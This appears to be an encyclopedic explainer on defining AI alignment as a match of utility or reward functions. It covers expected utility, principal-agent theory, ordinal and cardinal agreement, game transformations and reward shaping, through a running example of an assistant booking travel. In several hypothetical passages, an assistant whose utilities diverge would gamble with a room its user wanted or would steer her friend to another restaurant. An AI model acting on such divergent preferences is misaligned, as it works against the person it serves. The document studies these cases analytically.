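# Alignment as a match between an AI's utility function and a person's

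## What does the strict definition of alignment say?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Researchers use the word "alignment" in several senses. Alignment is a relation between two things, so any definition must specify what should match what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort the definitions now current in machine learning into three families. For some researchers, an AI's measurable behaviour should match its developers' intentions, as when a chatbot learns to follow instructions. Others ask whether AI systems in actual use meet some outside standard of social good. A third group considers very capable future systems and asks what state of the world such a system would steer towards, because one with the wrong target might take control away from people.

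The strict definition, which draws on economics, says that an AI is aligned with a person if and only if both have the same utility function. Two functions count as the same if they represent the same preferences. The definition assumes that a utility function or a reward function can represent what a person prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this assumption as common among researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour.

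### Utility functions and where the numbers come from

Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to book her train to a wedding in another city. Maya is the principal, and the assistant is the agent that acts on her behalf. She could arrive just in time, arrive two hours early and wait in the cold, or miss the ceremony. If she takes the early train, she will certainly arrive early and wait in the cold. The late train is a lottery, an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. It gives her a 90% chance of arriving just in time and a 10% chance of missing the ceremony.

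A utility function gives each outcome a number. Say Maya's numbers are 100 for arriving just in time, 95 for the cold wait and 0 for missing the ceremony. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The late train comes to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The early train comes to 95, so Maya prefers it.

It may look as if somebody has to read these numbers out of Maya's head. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that her preferences between lotteries are enough, provided that they obey four axioms. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, the axioms require the following:

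- Completeness: of any two lotteries, Maya prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is never simply unable to compare.
- Transitivity: if she likes L₁ at least as much as L₂, and L₂ at least as much as L₃, then she likes L₁ at least as much as L₃.
- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in her ranking, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good to her as L₂. This excludes outcomes of infinite value.
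- Independence: if she prefers L₁ to L₂, she also prefers a given chance of L₁ to the same chance of L₂ when the remaining probability leads to the same third lottery in both cases.

The theorem then guarantees a utility function u such that Maya likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. (Whether real people obey the axioms is a separate matter, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do not.)

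The proof is constructive. It assigns 100 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, Maya is indifferent between the cold wait for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, at some probability of the best. If that probability is 95%, the cold wait gets 95. By independence, she can then replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and she takes the lottery with the higher chance.

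Only the numbers at the top and bottom of the scale were free choices. If they were 210 and 10 instead, the cold wait would be worth 200 and the late train 190, and Maya would still take the early train. Every number would be doubled and then increased by 10. This is a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and then adding a constant. The theorem fixes a utility function only up to such a transformation, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. So having "the same utility function" cannot mean having the same numbers. The theorem also gives no meaning to the claim that Maya's 95 is more than another person's 80.

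Some philosophers think the numbers in a utility function measure something real, such as strength of desire. Others think they are only a convenient way to write down preferences. The strict definition does not depend on who is right, because it compares only preferences.

The strict definition leaves out beliefs, though. The theorem above takes the probabilities as given. For cases where a person has to supply her own, later versions of the theorem derive both a utility function and a probability function from her preferences. An assistant can match her utility function and still have a different probability function. If an assistant had exactly Maya's utilities but gave the late train a 97% chance of arriving on time, it would book the late train.

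### Choices that follow one another

Booking a train is a single choice, but much of the research on how AI systems learn deals with long sequences of choices, usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function that assigns a reward to each step, and a discount factor γ, commonly between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An assistant that managed Maya's whole journey would face states such as "on the platform, one connection left" and choose actions such as rebooking or waiting. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one course of events, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1. Each policy amounts to a lottery over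 courses of events, and ranking all policies by their expected return gives the policy ordering. Return plays the role that utility played in the single choice, and two reward functions match exactly when they give the same policy ordering.

### The definition in symbols

Write U_P for the principal's utility function and U_A for the agent's. On the strict definition, the agent is aligned with the principal if and only if there are numbers a and b, with a above zero, such that for every outcome

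U_A = a·U_P + b

The definition requires a to be positive. If a were zero, the agent would be indifferent between all outcomes, and if it were negative, the agent would prefer whatever the principal likes least. The words "for every outcome" matter even more, because in decision theory an outcome includes, strictly speaking, everything about the world that the person cares about. An assistant whose utilities match Maya's for trains and weddings, but which is indifferent to her bank balance, has a different utility function from hers. The definition doesn't allow partial matches either, so the match fails if the agent ranks even one trivial pair of lotteries differently.

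The definition does set a standard before anything happens. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people often reconstruct the target of alignment from how things turned out, and that researchers should instead judge a system against a target fixed in advance. U_P is such a target. If the assistant booked the early train on good evidence, it was aligned even if the train breaks down and Maya misses the wedding.

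### From fee schedules to AI

The formula is older than the field of AI alignment. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a decision to another party whose interests may differ, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an AI with a badly specified objective as a case of the same problem. In the economists' version the agent gets a fee. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), considers an agent who chooses an act, after which chance determines a payoff w. The agent keeps a fee f, which depends on the payoff, and the principal keeps the rest. With U for the principal's utility function and G for the agent's, Ross states what he calls the similarity condition:

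U[w − f] = a·G[f] + b, with a above zero

If the fee schedule satisfies this condition, the two parties have the same attitude to risky payoffs, and the agent always chooses the act the principal most wants. Ross credits the approach to a 1968 paper by the economist Robert Wilson, *The theory of syndicates*.

For example, suppose the agent and the principal both value money logarithmically, so that doubling a sum adds the same utility whatever its size. The agent keeps a fifth of the payoff w, and the principal gets the rest. The agent's utility is then ln(0.2w) and the principal's is ln(0.8w), which is always higher by ln 4. So a = 1 and b = ln 4, and the two rank all gambles the same way.

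The principal and the agent still want different things, however. Every dollar of the agent's fee comes from the principal, so they would disagree about the agent's share if they renegotiated the contract. Similarity is a property of the fee schedule that leads them to agree on what to do despite this conflict, provided they hold the same beliefs about chance. The strict definition uses the same algebra without the contract, so the agent has to prefer what the principal prefers even when no fee gives it a reason to.

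Even the economic version applies only in narrow cases. Ross asked when a fee schedule could satisfy similarity and also be efficient, meaning that no other schedule would make one party better off without making the other worse off. He found that the fee must be a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the payoff, and that this works only for a class of utility functions he called very limited. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, later corrected Wilson's main result by showing that when the members of a group hold different beliefs, such linear contracts are sufficient for a syndicate but not necessary. Harris and Raviv (1979) point to a larger gap, which is that in Wilson's and Ross's models the parties' incentives diverge only because their attitudes to risk differ, whereas most real agents would also like to do less work.

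Gordon Worley's attempt to state the alignment problem formally starts with U_A = U_H, where U_A is the AI's utility function and U_H is humanity's. He gives two reasons for dropping this equation. Humanity may not have consistent preferences, in which case nobody can construct U_H. An AI will also probably have preferences about things humanity is indifferent to, such as details of its own implementation that don't affect its observed behaviour. Requiring equality would rule out these preferences for no benefit. Worley concludes that the AI's utility function need only be compatible with humanity's, and replaces the equation with a one-way condition.

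Both objections still hold when the equation allows for a and b. If U_H does not exist, a·U_H + b does not exist either. And wherever U_P gives two outcomes the same number, a·U_P + b does too, so an agent that matches exactly still cannot prefer one to the other. The first objection is weaker for Maya than for humanity, because she is one person, but the second applies fully to her. The second objection shows that the strict definition requires more than a principal needs, though a principal may think the excess harmless.

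### A goal for some, a yardstick for others

A writer can define alignment as the match or use the match only as a standard to compare other things against. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can earn their users' trust, uses a looser version of the match as its definition. It counts an AI's values as aligned with a person's when their utility functions are approximately equivalent, within some tolerance. But a tolerance needs a common scale, because numbers that are far apart can express the same preferences, as Maya's two sets do (100, 95 and 0, and 210, 200 and 10).

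In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) first convert every utility function to a standard form, so that functions expressing the same preferences become identical. They then score an agent's alignment as one minus half the distance between its standardised function and its principal's. An exact match in preferences scores 1, the top of the scale, and opposite preferences score 0. They separately measure how capable the agent is of getting what it prefers.

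*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a perfectly aligned model as an "aspirational point of comparison". In its example, a doctor consults several AI models, each of which wants good treatment for her patients but also favours one drug company's products. No single model shares her utility function, but if their biases cancel out, the average of their functions matches hers. Collina and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, competition between the models leaves her about as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. The exact match is thus the standard of comparison in a result showing that a user can sometimes do without it. The paper also presents the match as a goal, describing developers who aim for the user's utility function in training but miss because the task is hard. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) likewise uses the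 principal's utility function as a standard, in this case to judge the harm done by an incomplete substitute.

Someone can use the definition in either way without believing that matching goals are enough in practice. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that people usually describe alignment in terms of goals, while the principal ultimately cares about what the agent does. Matching goals remove the direct alignment problem only when the link from goals to actions is clear and perfectly known.

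The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first used "the alignment problem" for the task of building systems that share human preferences. He later settled on a looser definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them is aligned in this sense even if she prefers oranges, because the definition concerns the assistant's motive. Under the strict definition, a false belief about her taste also leaves the assistant aligned, but a utility function that scores apples above oranges makes it misaligned. The strict definition also covers much more of the principal's life. An assistant with Maya's utility function would care about her parents' health as much as she does, even though she only asked it for a train ticket. Christiano's wording also leaves room for an AI that values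 only computing time and books trains faithfully in exchange for it, while the strict definition would count that AI as misaligned. Such an arrangement can work well. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites the economists Laffont and Martimort for the point that a contract can perfectly control an agent whose objectives conflict with the principal's if neither side has private information. But the arrangement works only as long as the principal can see what the agent sees and can keep up the payments.

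### Two charges

There are two main objections to the strict definition. The first is that an exact match is too hard to achieve. Maya may have no consistent utility function, and if she has one, there may be no way to find it, put it into a machine and confirm that it is there. An approximate match may not be enough if small differences can do great harm. The second objection is that even an exact match guarantees too little. An agent with precisely her utility function can still hold false beliefs or fail to coordinate with her, and her preferences may change after the match is made. The title *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* states both objections, but against alignment in general. The objections are independent, because a perfect method for copying Maya's utility function into a machine would answer the first but not the second.

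## When do two utility functions express the same preferences?

Suppose Maya also needs a hotel room for the night of the wedding. She could end up with no room, a plain room or a room with a sea view. Her utilities for these outcomes are 0, 6 and 10, and the assistant's are 0, 3 and 10. The assistant can either book the plain room now or hold out for a sea view, with an even chance of getting one and an even chance of leaving Maya with no room.

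| | No room | Plain room | Sea view | Even gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | Plain room |
| Assistant | 0 | 3 | 10 | 5 | Gamble |

Maya and the assistant rank the outcomes in the same order, which economists call ordinal agreement, but the assistant takes a gamble that Maya would refuse. The strict definition requires cardinal agreement, which means that they rank all lotteries in the same order too.

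Any change to the numbers that keeps the larger ones larger preserves the order of the outcomes. For example, squaring Maya's utilities gives 0, 36 and 100. But the gamble is then worth 50 and the plain room 36, so the squared function describes somebody who would take the gamble. Doubling her utilities and adding 1 gives 1, 13 and 21. The gamble is then worth 11 and the plain room 13, so she still books the room. The same change turns the assistant's numbers into 1, 7 and 21, and it still prefers the gamble.

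Replacing u with 2u + 1 doesn't change the plain room's relative position between the other two outcomes. It stays 60% of the way up Maya's scale, since (6 − 0)/(10 − 0) and (13 − 1)/(21 − 1) both equal 0.6. So she would gamble only if the chance of a sea view were above 60%, while the assistant would gamble at anything above 30%. They make opposite choices when the chance is between 30% and 60% and the same choice otherwise, so the difference would never show in the assistant's choices if it met only very good and very poor odds.

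With more outcomes there are more positions to compare, so a standard form helps. Sourbut and colleagues shift each utility function and then rescale it. In their experiments, they subtract the average utility, then divide each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results. Maya's function becomes roughly −0.75, 0.09 and 0.66, whether it starts as 0, 6 and 10 or as 1, 13 and 21. The assistant's becomes −0.60, −0.18 and 0.78. This pair scores about 0.83 on their alignment scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly high even though the assistant gambles with a room Maya wanted to keep.

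### Rankings as training data

The difference between the two kinds of agreement matters for chatbots because developers commonly train them on ordinal judgments, in which people say which of two responses is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two candidate models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B gives slightly better responses on the other two, so model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the developer should want model A by a wide margin. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. The result doesn't depend on conflict between people, because the preferences all belong to one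 developer.

Many existing methods estimate how strong a preference is using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that infers strength from how often people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that these frequencies can be the same even when the stakes differ. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe.

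They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to get the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons, so the amounts evidently carry information that the comparisons lack. It is less clear that the amounts measure utility, because the method assumes that five dollars are worth exactly five times as much to a person as one dollar, and nobody in the study had to pay.

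### A condition that runs one way

Worley, who gave up on equating the AI's utility function with humanity's, put a one-way condition in its place. With Maya as the principal, it says that for any two options x and y:

if U_P(x) ≤ U_P(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

Worley wanted an agent that follows the principal wherever she has a preference and may go its own way wherever she has none. The formula guarantees neither. An assistant that gives all three hotel outcomes a 5 passes because it never ranks x above y, but it has no reason to find Maya a bed. It scores 0.5 on Sourbut and colleagues' measure, halfway between a perfect match and opposite preferences. Where Maya is indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions, so the assistant must be indifferent too.

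It isn't enough to add that the agent must prefer something to something else. An assistant with utilities 0, 0 and 10 would meet that requirement and Worley's formula as well, but once the sea view had gone it would not care whether Maya got the plain room or none. The condition has to cover every strict preference that she has:

if U_P(x) < U_P(y), then U_A(x) < U_A(y)

This excludes both assistants, unless Maya is indifferent to everything. Replacing Worley's formula with it also restores the freedom he wanted, because it doesn't constrain how an assistant ranks options that Maya values equally. Combining the two gives full ordinal agreement.

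However, if the options are only outcomes, the assistant with utilities 0, 3 and 10 still passes. To exclude it, the condition must apply to lotteries, but then an assistant again loses the freedom to have preferences where Maya is indifferent. Suppose an assistant has exactly Maya's utilities, plus 1 whenever it can store the booking in its favourite file format, and Maya is indifferent to the format. It can choose a certain sea view with the booking in the other format, which is worth 10 to both of them. Or it can choose its favourite format with a 95% chance of a sea view and a 5% chance of no room, which is worth 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 1 = 10.5 to the assistant but only 9.5 to Maya. The assistant takes the risk, while Maya would choose the certain sea view.

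If the assistant cared less about the file format, it would accept a smaller risk to get it, but it would still accept some. When an agent maximises expected utility, any private preference it has will outweigh Maya's in some lottery. The repaired condition, applied to every lottery, therefore amounts to the strict definition, which much weakens one of Worley's two reasons for abandoning equality. An agent could safely keep a private preference that it used only to break exact ties, but it would then violate the continuity axiom and have no utility function to compare with Maya's. In practice, the preference for a file format may be harmless if the assistant never has to trade the format against the room.

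### The same choice from one menu

Agreement on the best option in a given menu is weaker still. If all three hotel outcomes are available for certain, Maya and the assistant both choose the sea view. So would an assistant with utilities 5, 0 and 10, even though it prefers leaving her without a room to putting her in a plain one. Nobody would notice this difference until the sea view was unavailable. A choice from one menu shows only that the chooser likes that option at least as much as each of the others. It doesn't show how the chooser ranks the others, or how far apart any of the options are in utility.

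Offering Maya more choices narrows down her utility function. On a scale where no room is worth 0 and the sea view is worth 10, the plain room is worth more than 5 to her if she prefers it to a 50% chance of the sea view and otherwise no room. If she gives it up for a 70% chance, it is worth less than 7. An assistant that agrees with her about the best and worst outcomes and makes the same two choices also values the plain room between 5 and 7, but its value could be 5.5 where hers is 6. The assistant would then give up the plain room for a 57% chance of the sea view, and Maya would not.

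Guaranteeing cardinal agreement requires a much richer set of menus. Including every pair of lotteries over the outcomes is enough, but a smaller set also works: every pair of certain outcomes, plus menus that offer each outcome for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, at every probability. If Maya and the assistant switch from the certain outcome to the gamble at the same probability each time, their utility functions differ only by a positive affine transformation. This holds if both obey the four axioms and the comparison covers all the options each would be willing to take. Without the second condition, the wholly indifferent assistant might match Maya's choices by luck.

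Like a short list of menus, a measure of alignment can make different preferences look identical. Sourbut and colleagues point out that this can happen when the measure gives some outcomes no weight. If the plain room gets no weight, Maya and her assistant both have 0 and 10, which counts as a perfect match. Sourbut and colleagues generally give every outcome some weight. They don't limit the measure to likely outcomes because, in their view, how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree.

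### Choices that depend on other people

In a game, the outcome also depends on what the other players do. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given a belief about the others' actions. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) defines two games as best-response equivalent if every player has the same best responses in both, whatever the player believes.

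Suppose Maya wants to have dinner with her friend Tom the night before the wedding. Tom chooses a restaurant for himself, and the assistant chooses one for Maya.

| Maya goes to | Tom goes to | Maya's utility | Assistant's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 4 | 4 |
| Thai | Italian | 0 | 0 |
| Italian | Thai | 0 | 5 |
| Thai | Thai | 2 | 7 |

The assistant's utilities equal Maya's, plus 5 for each outcome in which Tom goes to the Thai restaurant. This bonus doesn't depend on where the assistant sends Maya, so it doesn't affect that choice. Maya and the assistant would both choose Italian if the chance that Tom does is above one third, and Thai if it is below. But Maya's favourite outcome is dinner together at the Italian restaurant, while the assistant's is dinner together at the Thai one. The assistant also prefers Maya alone at the Italian restaurant, with Tom at the Thai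 one, to the dinner she wants most. If it could send Tom a message, it would have reason to direct him to the Thai restaurant even if Maya were at the Italian one.

In general, a player's best responses stay the same if

U_A(own action, others' actions) = w·U_P(own action, others' actions) + Q(others' actions)

with w above zero. In the strict definition b is one number for all outcomes, whereas Q can vary with what the others do. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, illustrates the formula with payoffs in dollars. One can multiply a player's payoffs by 5, or add 10 dollars to every outcome in which the opponent plays his third strategy, and her best responses won't change. Game theorists often call this too a positive affine transformation, which is a wider use of the term than the one in the strict definition.

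Two particular games can be best-response equivalent without fitting even this formula. In one of Morris and Ui's examples, a player can make one of two bets or stay out. The opponent picks 1, 2 or 3. A bet on 1 wins one stake if the opponent picks 1, loses one if the pick is 2 and loses two if it is 3. A bet on 3 is the mirror image. Maya's stake is 1 unit of utility on the first bet and 3 on the second, and the assistant's stakes are the reverse. The size of a stake doesn't affect whether a bet is worth taking, and no belief makes both bets worth taking, so the two agree on what to do under any shared belief. Suppose they think the opponent will pick 2 with a probability of 60%, and 1 or 3 with 20% each. Either bet loses 0.8 stakes on average, so both stay out. Their agreement depends on having that option. Without it, Maya would bet on 1, where she expects to lose 0.8 units rather than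 2.4, and the assistant would bet on 3.

Tewolde's main theorem doesn't conflict with this example, because it concerns rules for changing payoffs that must preserve everyone's best responses in every game. Any such rule that changes each payoff separately must have the form with w and Q. Even this broader requirement doesn't restrict Q, so it doesn't determine which outcomes the player would like to see.

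Q can also decide whether an outcome is good for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. If we subtract 6 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates, defecting is still the best choice whatever the other does, but mutual defection, at 1 each, becomes the best outcome for both, and mutual cooperation gives each −3. An observer who saw only that both players defect could not tell which of the two games they were playing. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove a general version of this result for games that have at least one equilibrium in which nobody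 randomises. By changing only the terms that depend only on others' actions, one can make these equilibria exactly the outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

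## When do two reward functions set the same objective?

A utility function scores an outcome once, but a reward function assigns a number to every step, and only the total, called the return, determines which policy is better. Moving reward from one step to another can leave every total unchanged, so two reward functions can look quite different and still represent the same preferences.

Suppose Maya's assistant can take her to the wedding by two routes. The inland route gives a reward of 0 for the first leg and 10 for the second, which gets her there on time. The coastal route gives 1 for the first leg, because she likes the view, and 0 for the second, because she arrives too late. Without discounting, the returns are 10 and 1.

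Now give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ. Potential-based shaping adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. If the junction in the middle of the inland route has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for the first inland leg becomes 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and the reward for the second becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

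| Route | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | 0, then 10 | 10, then 0 | 10 |
| Coastal | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 1 |

The assistant now gets its 10 at the junction instead of at the wedding, but neither total has changed. (An agent that looked only one leg ahead would switch from the coastal route to the inland one.)

### Why the added terms cancel

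Call the states that the assistant passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Once each step has been discounted, shaping adds these amounts to the return:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line reappears with a minus sign in the next line, so the two cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the process never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero and the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect where the process starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the policy ordering stays the same.

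The same holds from any later state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping lowers the agent's expected return from a state s by Φ(s), whatever policy it follows. Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the differences between their expected returns do not change. This resembles the restaurant game, where a bonus that depended only on Tom's choice did not change where the assistant sent Maya.

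The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry something up a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path between them. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, work out this analogy and prove a converse, that a reward function is a pure shaping term if its returns depend only on the starting state.

Adding the same number to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every state adds −18 + 20 = 2 to each reward, which raises every policy's total discounted reward by 20.

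Equivalent rewards can be hard to recognise. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), Jenner and Gleave took a grid of 100 squares in which only one corner square had a reward, and added shaping with random potentials, which made the reward function very hard to read. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the potentials that gave the simplest equivalent reward, and recovered something close to the original. The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons. Much of the noise remained, which suggests that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one.

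### What a designer can safely add

Shaping began as a training aid. When a reward comes only at the end of a long task, developers often add smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent. But if the assistant gets a bonus of 1 for every leg that brings Maya closer to the wedding, and no penalty for legs that take her away, it can collect bonuses forever by shuttling her between two stations. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises towards the wedding, and there is no discounting, the leg back subtracts exactly what the leg forward added.

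In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that were not potential-based. They also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping and positive scaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

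The theorem leaves open that some other addition may be harmless in the designer's actual environment. Suppose she adds a bonus for travelling from Maya's home to the wedding in a single leg. If no direct train exists, the bonus changes nothing. If one exists but arrives too late, the bonus may lead the assistant to take it. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't rule out a late direct train, so the theorem concerns only what she can guarantee in advance.

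The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more. Maya's assistant, for example, can read a railway map even if it doesn't know which trains are running today. Jenner and colleagues extend the result to this kind of partial knowledge. When the designer can rule out some transitions, shaping is still the only addition that is always safe, provided that whenever two next states remain possible from a given state, different actions might lead to them.

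### The best policy and the whole ranking

Ng and colleagues asked which changes to a reward function preserve its optimal policies. This is a weaker requirement than preserving the ordering of all policies. Two reward functions can both rank the inland route first and still differ on which route is best if that line closes.

Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how far two rewards can differ while keeping the same optimal policies. Choose any new value ψ(s) for each state. The new rewards R₂ must then satisfy

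E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

where E is the average over the possible next states S′, and the two sides are equal only for the actions that were optimal before. The other actions have to fall short, but it doesn't matter by how much, so their order is free. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions with the same optimal policies can have different policy orderings in every environment except the very simplest, which has one state and two actions.

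The strict definition requires both reward functions to rank all policies in the same order. A practical reason to prefer it, as Skalse and colleagues point out, is that a learning algorithm often fails to find the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

The ordering also includes policies that randomise, so it reflects how strong the preferences are. In the hotel example, Maya ranks a coin toss between no room and the sea view below the plain room, while the assistant ranks it above. So in a single choice, two reward functions that order all policies the same way are in cardinal agreement.

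### Redistribution over next states

With several states, the answer gets an extra part. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions give the same policy ordering if and only if one can turn into the other through three kinds of change, in any order:

- potential-based shaping
- multiplication by a positive number
- redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same

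The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. These changes allow many different reward functions to set the same objective. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 combinations of state, action and next state, each with its own reward. According to Skalse and Abate, removing the differences due to shaping and redistribution leaves a space with only 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions.

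Redistribution is the least familiar of the three. Maya's earlier choice between the early and the late train can illustrate it, with her utilities as rewards. An assistant might get a reward of 0 if the late train arrives in time and 900 if it doesn't.

| | Arrives in time | Misses the ceremony | Average at 90% reliability | Average at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late train, Maya's rewards | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
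| Late train, assistant's rewards | 0 | 900 | 90 | 180 |
| Early train, both | – | – | 95 | 95 |

At 90% reliability, the late train is worth 90 on average under both functions. Maya and the assistant both prefer the early train, and they rank all policies that randomise between the two trains the same way. The two functions therefore match exactly under the policy-ordering standard, even though the assistant's function values Maya missing the wedding far more than her attending it.

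As utilities for outcomes, Maya's numbers (100, 95 and 0) and the assistant's (0, 95 and 900) would fail the strict definition. The difference doesn't affect the ordering of policies because the assistant can't choose between arriving and missing. It can only choose a train, and each train has fixed odds. So the test for rewards is weaker than the test for utilities, which covers all lotteries. Skalse and colleagues also consider the stronger test, in which two reward functions must agree on every lottery over the courses of events that can happen. This test rules out redistribution between possible next states. It still allows positive scaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to rewards for steps that can never occur.

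### The same rewards in another environment

Maya and the assistant make the same choice only while the late train's reliability is between about 89.4% and 95%. At 80%, Maya's average for the late train falls to 80, while the assistant's rises to 180, so the assistant books the train she least wants. Above 95%, Maya would switch to the late train and the assistant would stay with the early one.

This case is extreme, but it isn't a trick of the numbers. Write x for the reward if the late train arrives in time and y for the reward if it doesn't. Keeping the old average requires

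0.9x + 0.1y = 90

and the average at 80% reliability is 0.8x + 0.2y. Two equations with two unknowns have a solution whatever number the second average should equal. For an average of 200, x is −20 and y is 1,080. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result. Wherever the transition probabilities for an action have changed, redistribution in the old environment can give that action any average reward at all in the new one. They mention the case of a developer who learns a reward in a simulation that differs slightly from the real world.

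Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, meaning they rank policies in the same order, to 1, the greatest possible distance. If the transition probabilities change at all, even for a single action in a single state, functions that were at distance 0 in the old environment can be arbitrarily close to distance 1 in the new one. A smaller change requires more extreme rewards. If the reliability falls only from 90% to 89.9%, the assistant's average reward for the late train reaches 95, equal to that for the early train, when x is −410 and y is 4,590. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how often learned rewards contain such numbers.

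Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that has no chance of happening. If the late train never stops halfway in the training environment, the reward for stopping halfway could be a million without changing the objective there. That reward would matter only if the train could stop halfway, for example because of engineering works.

In much of the literature, rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate note that shaping then takes a different form. The reward for an action has to include the average potential of the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities. Rewards that are equivalent under one set of transition probabilities may therefore not be equivalent under another.

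Ordinary shaping, in which the reward depends on the next state, preserves the objective under any change in the transition probabilities, but not under a change in the discount factor. If the inland junction in the two-route example has a potential of −90, the inland rewards become −90 and 100, which still add up to 10 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, though, the shaped rewards come to −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the original ones to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The coastal route is worth 1 in either case, so an assistant with the original rewards still goes inland, while one with the shaped rewards goes along the coast. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the two discount factors can have this effect, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

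Even if two reward functions order policies the same way under all possible transition probabilities, they may not express the same preferences. Suppose boarding the late train is the only action that gives any reward. Maya's reward is 1 if the train arrives in time and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the assistant's rewards are the other way round. Whatever the odds of arriving in time, the average reward for boarding is between 0.5 and 1 under both functions, and the reward for everything else is 0. Both functions therefore rank policies by how much boarding they involve, with earlier boarding counting for more. The rankings match in every environment, even though Maya's reward is higher when the train is on time and the assistant's is higher when it isn't. Skalse and Abate, who give an abstract version of this case, trace it to the same cause as before: some lotteries over courses of events can't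 be produced by any choice of policy and transition probabilities.

### Journeys that end

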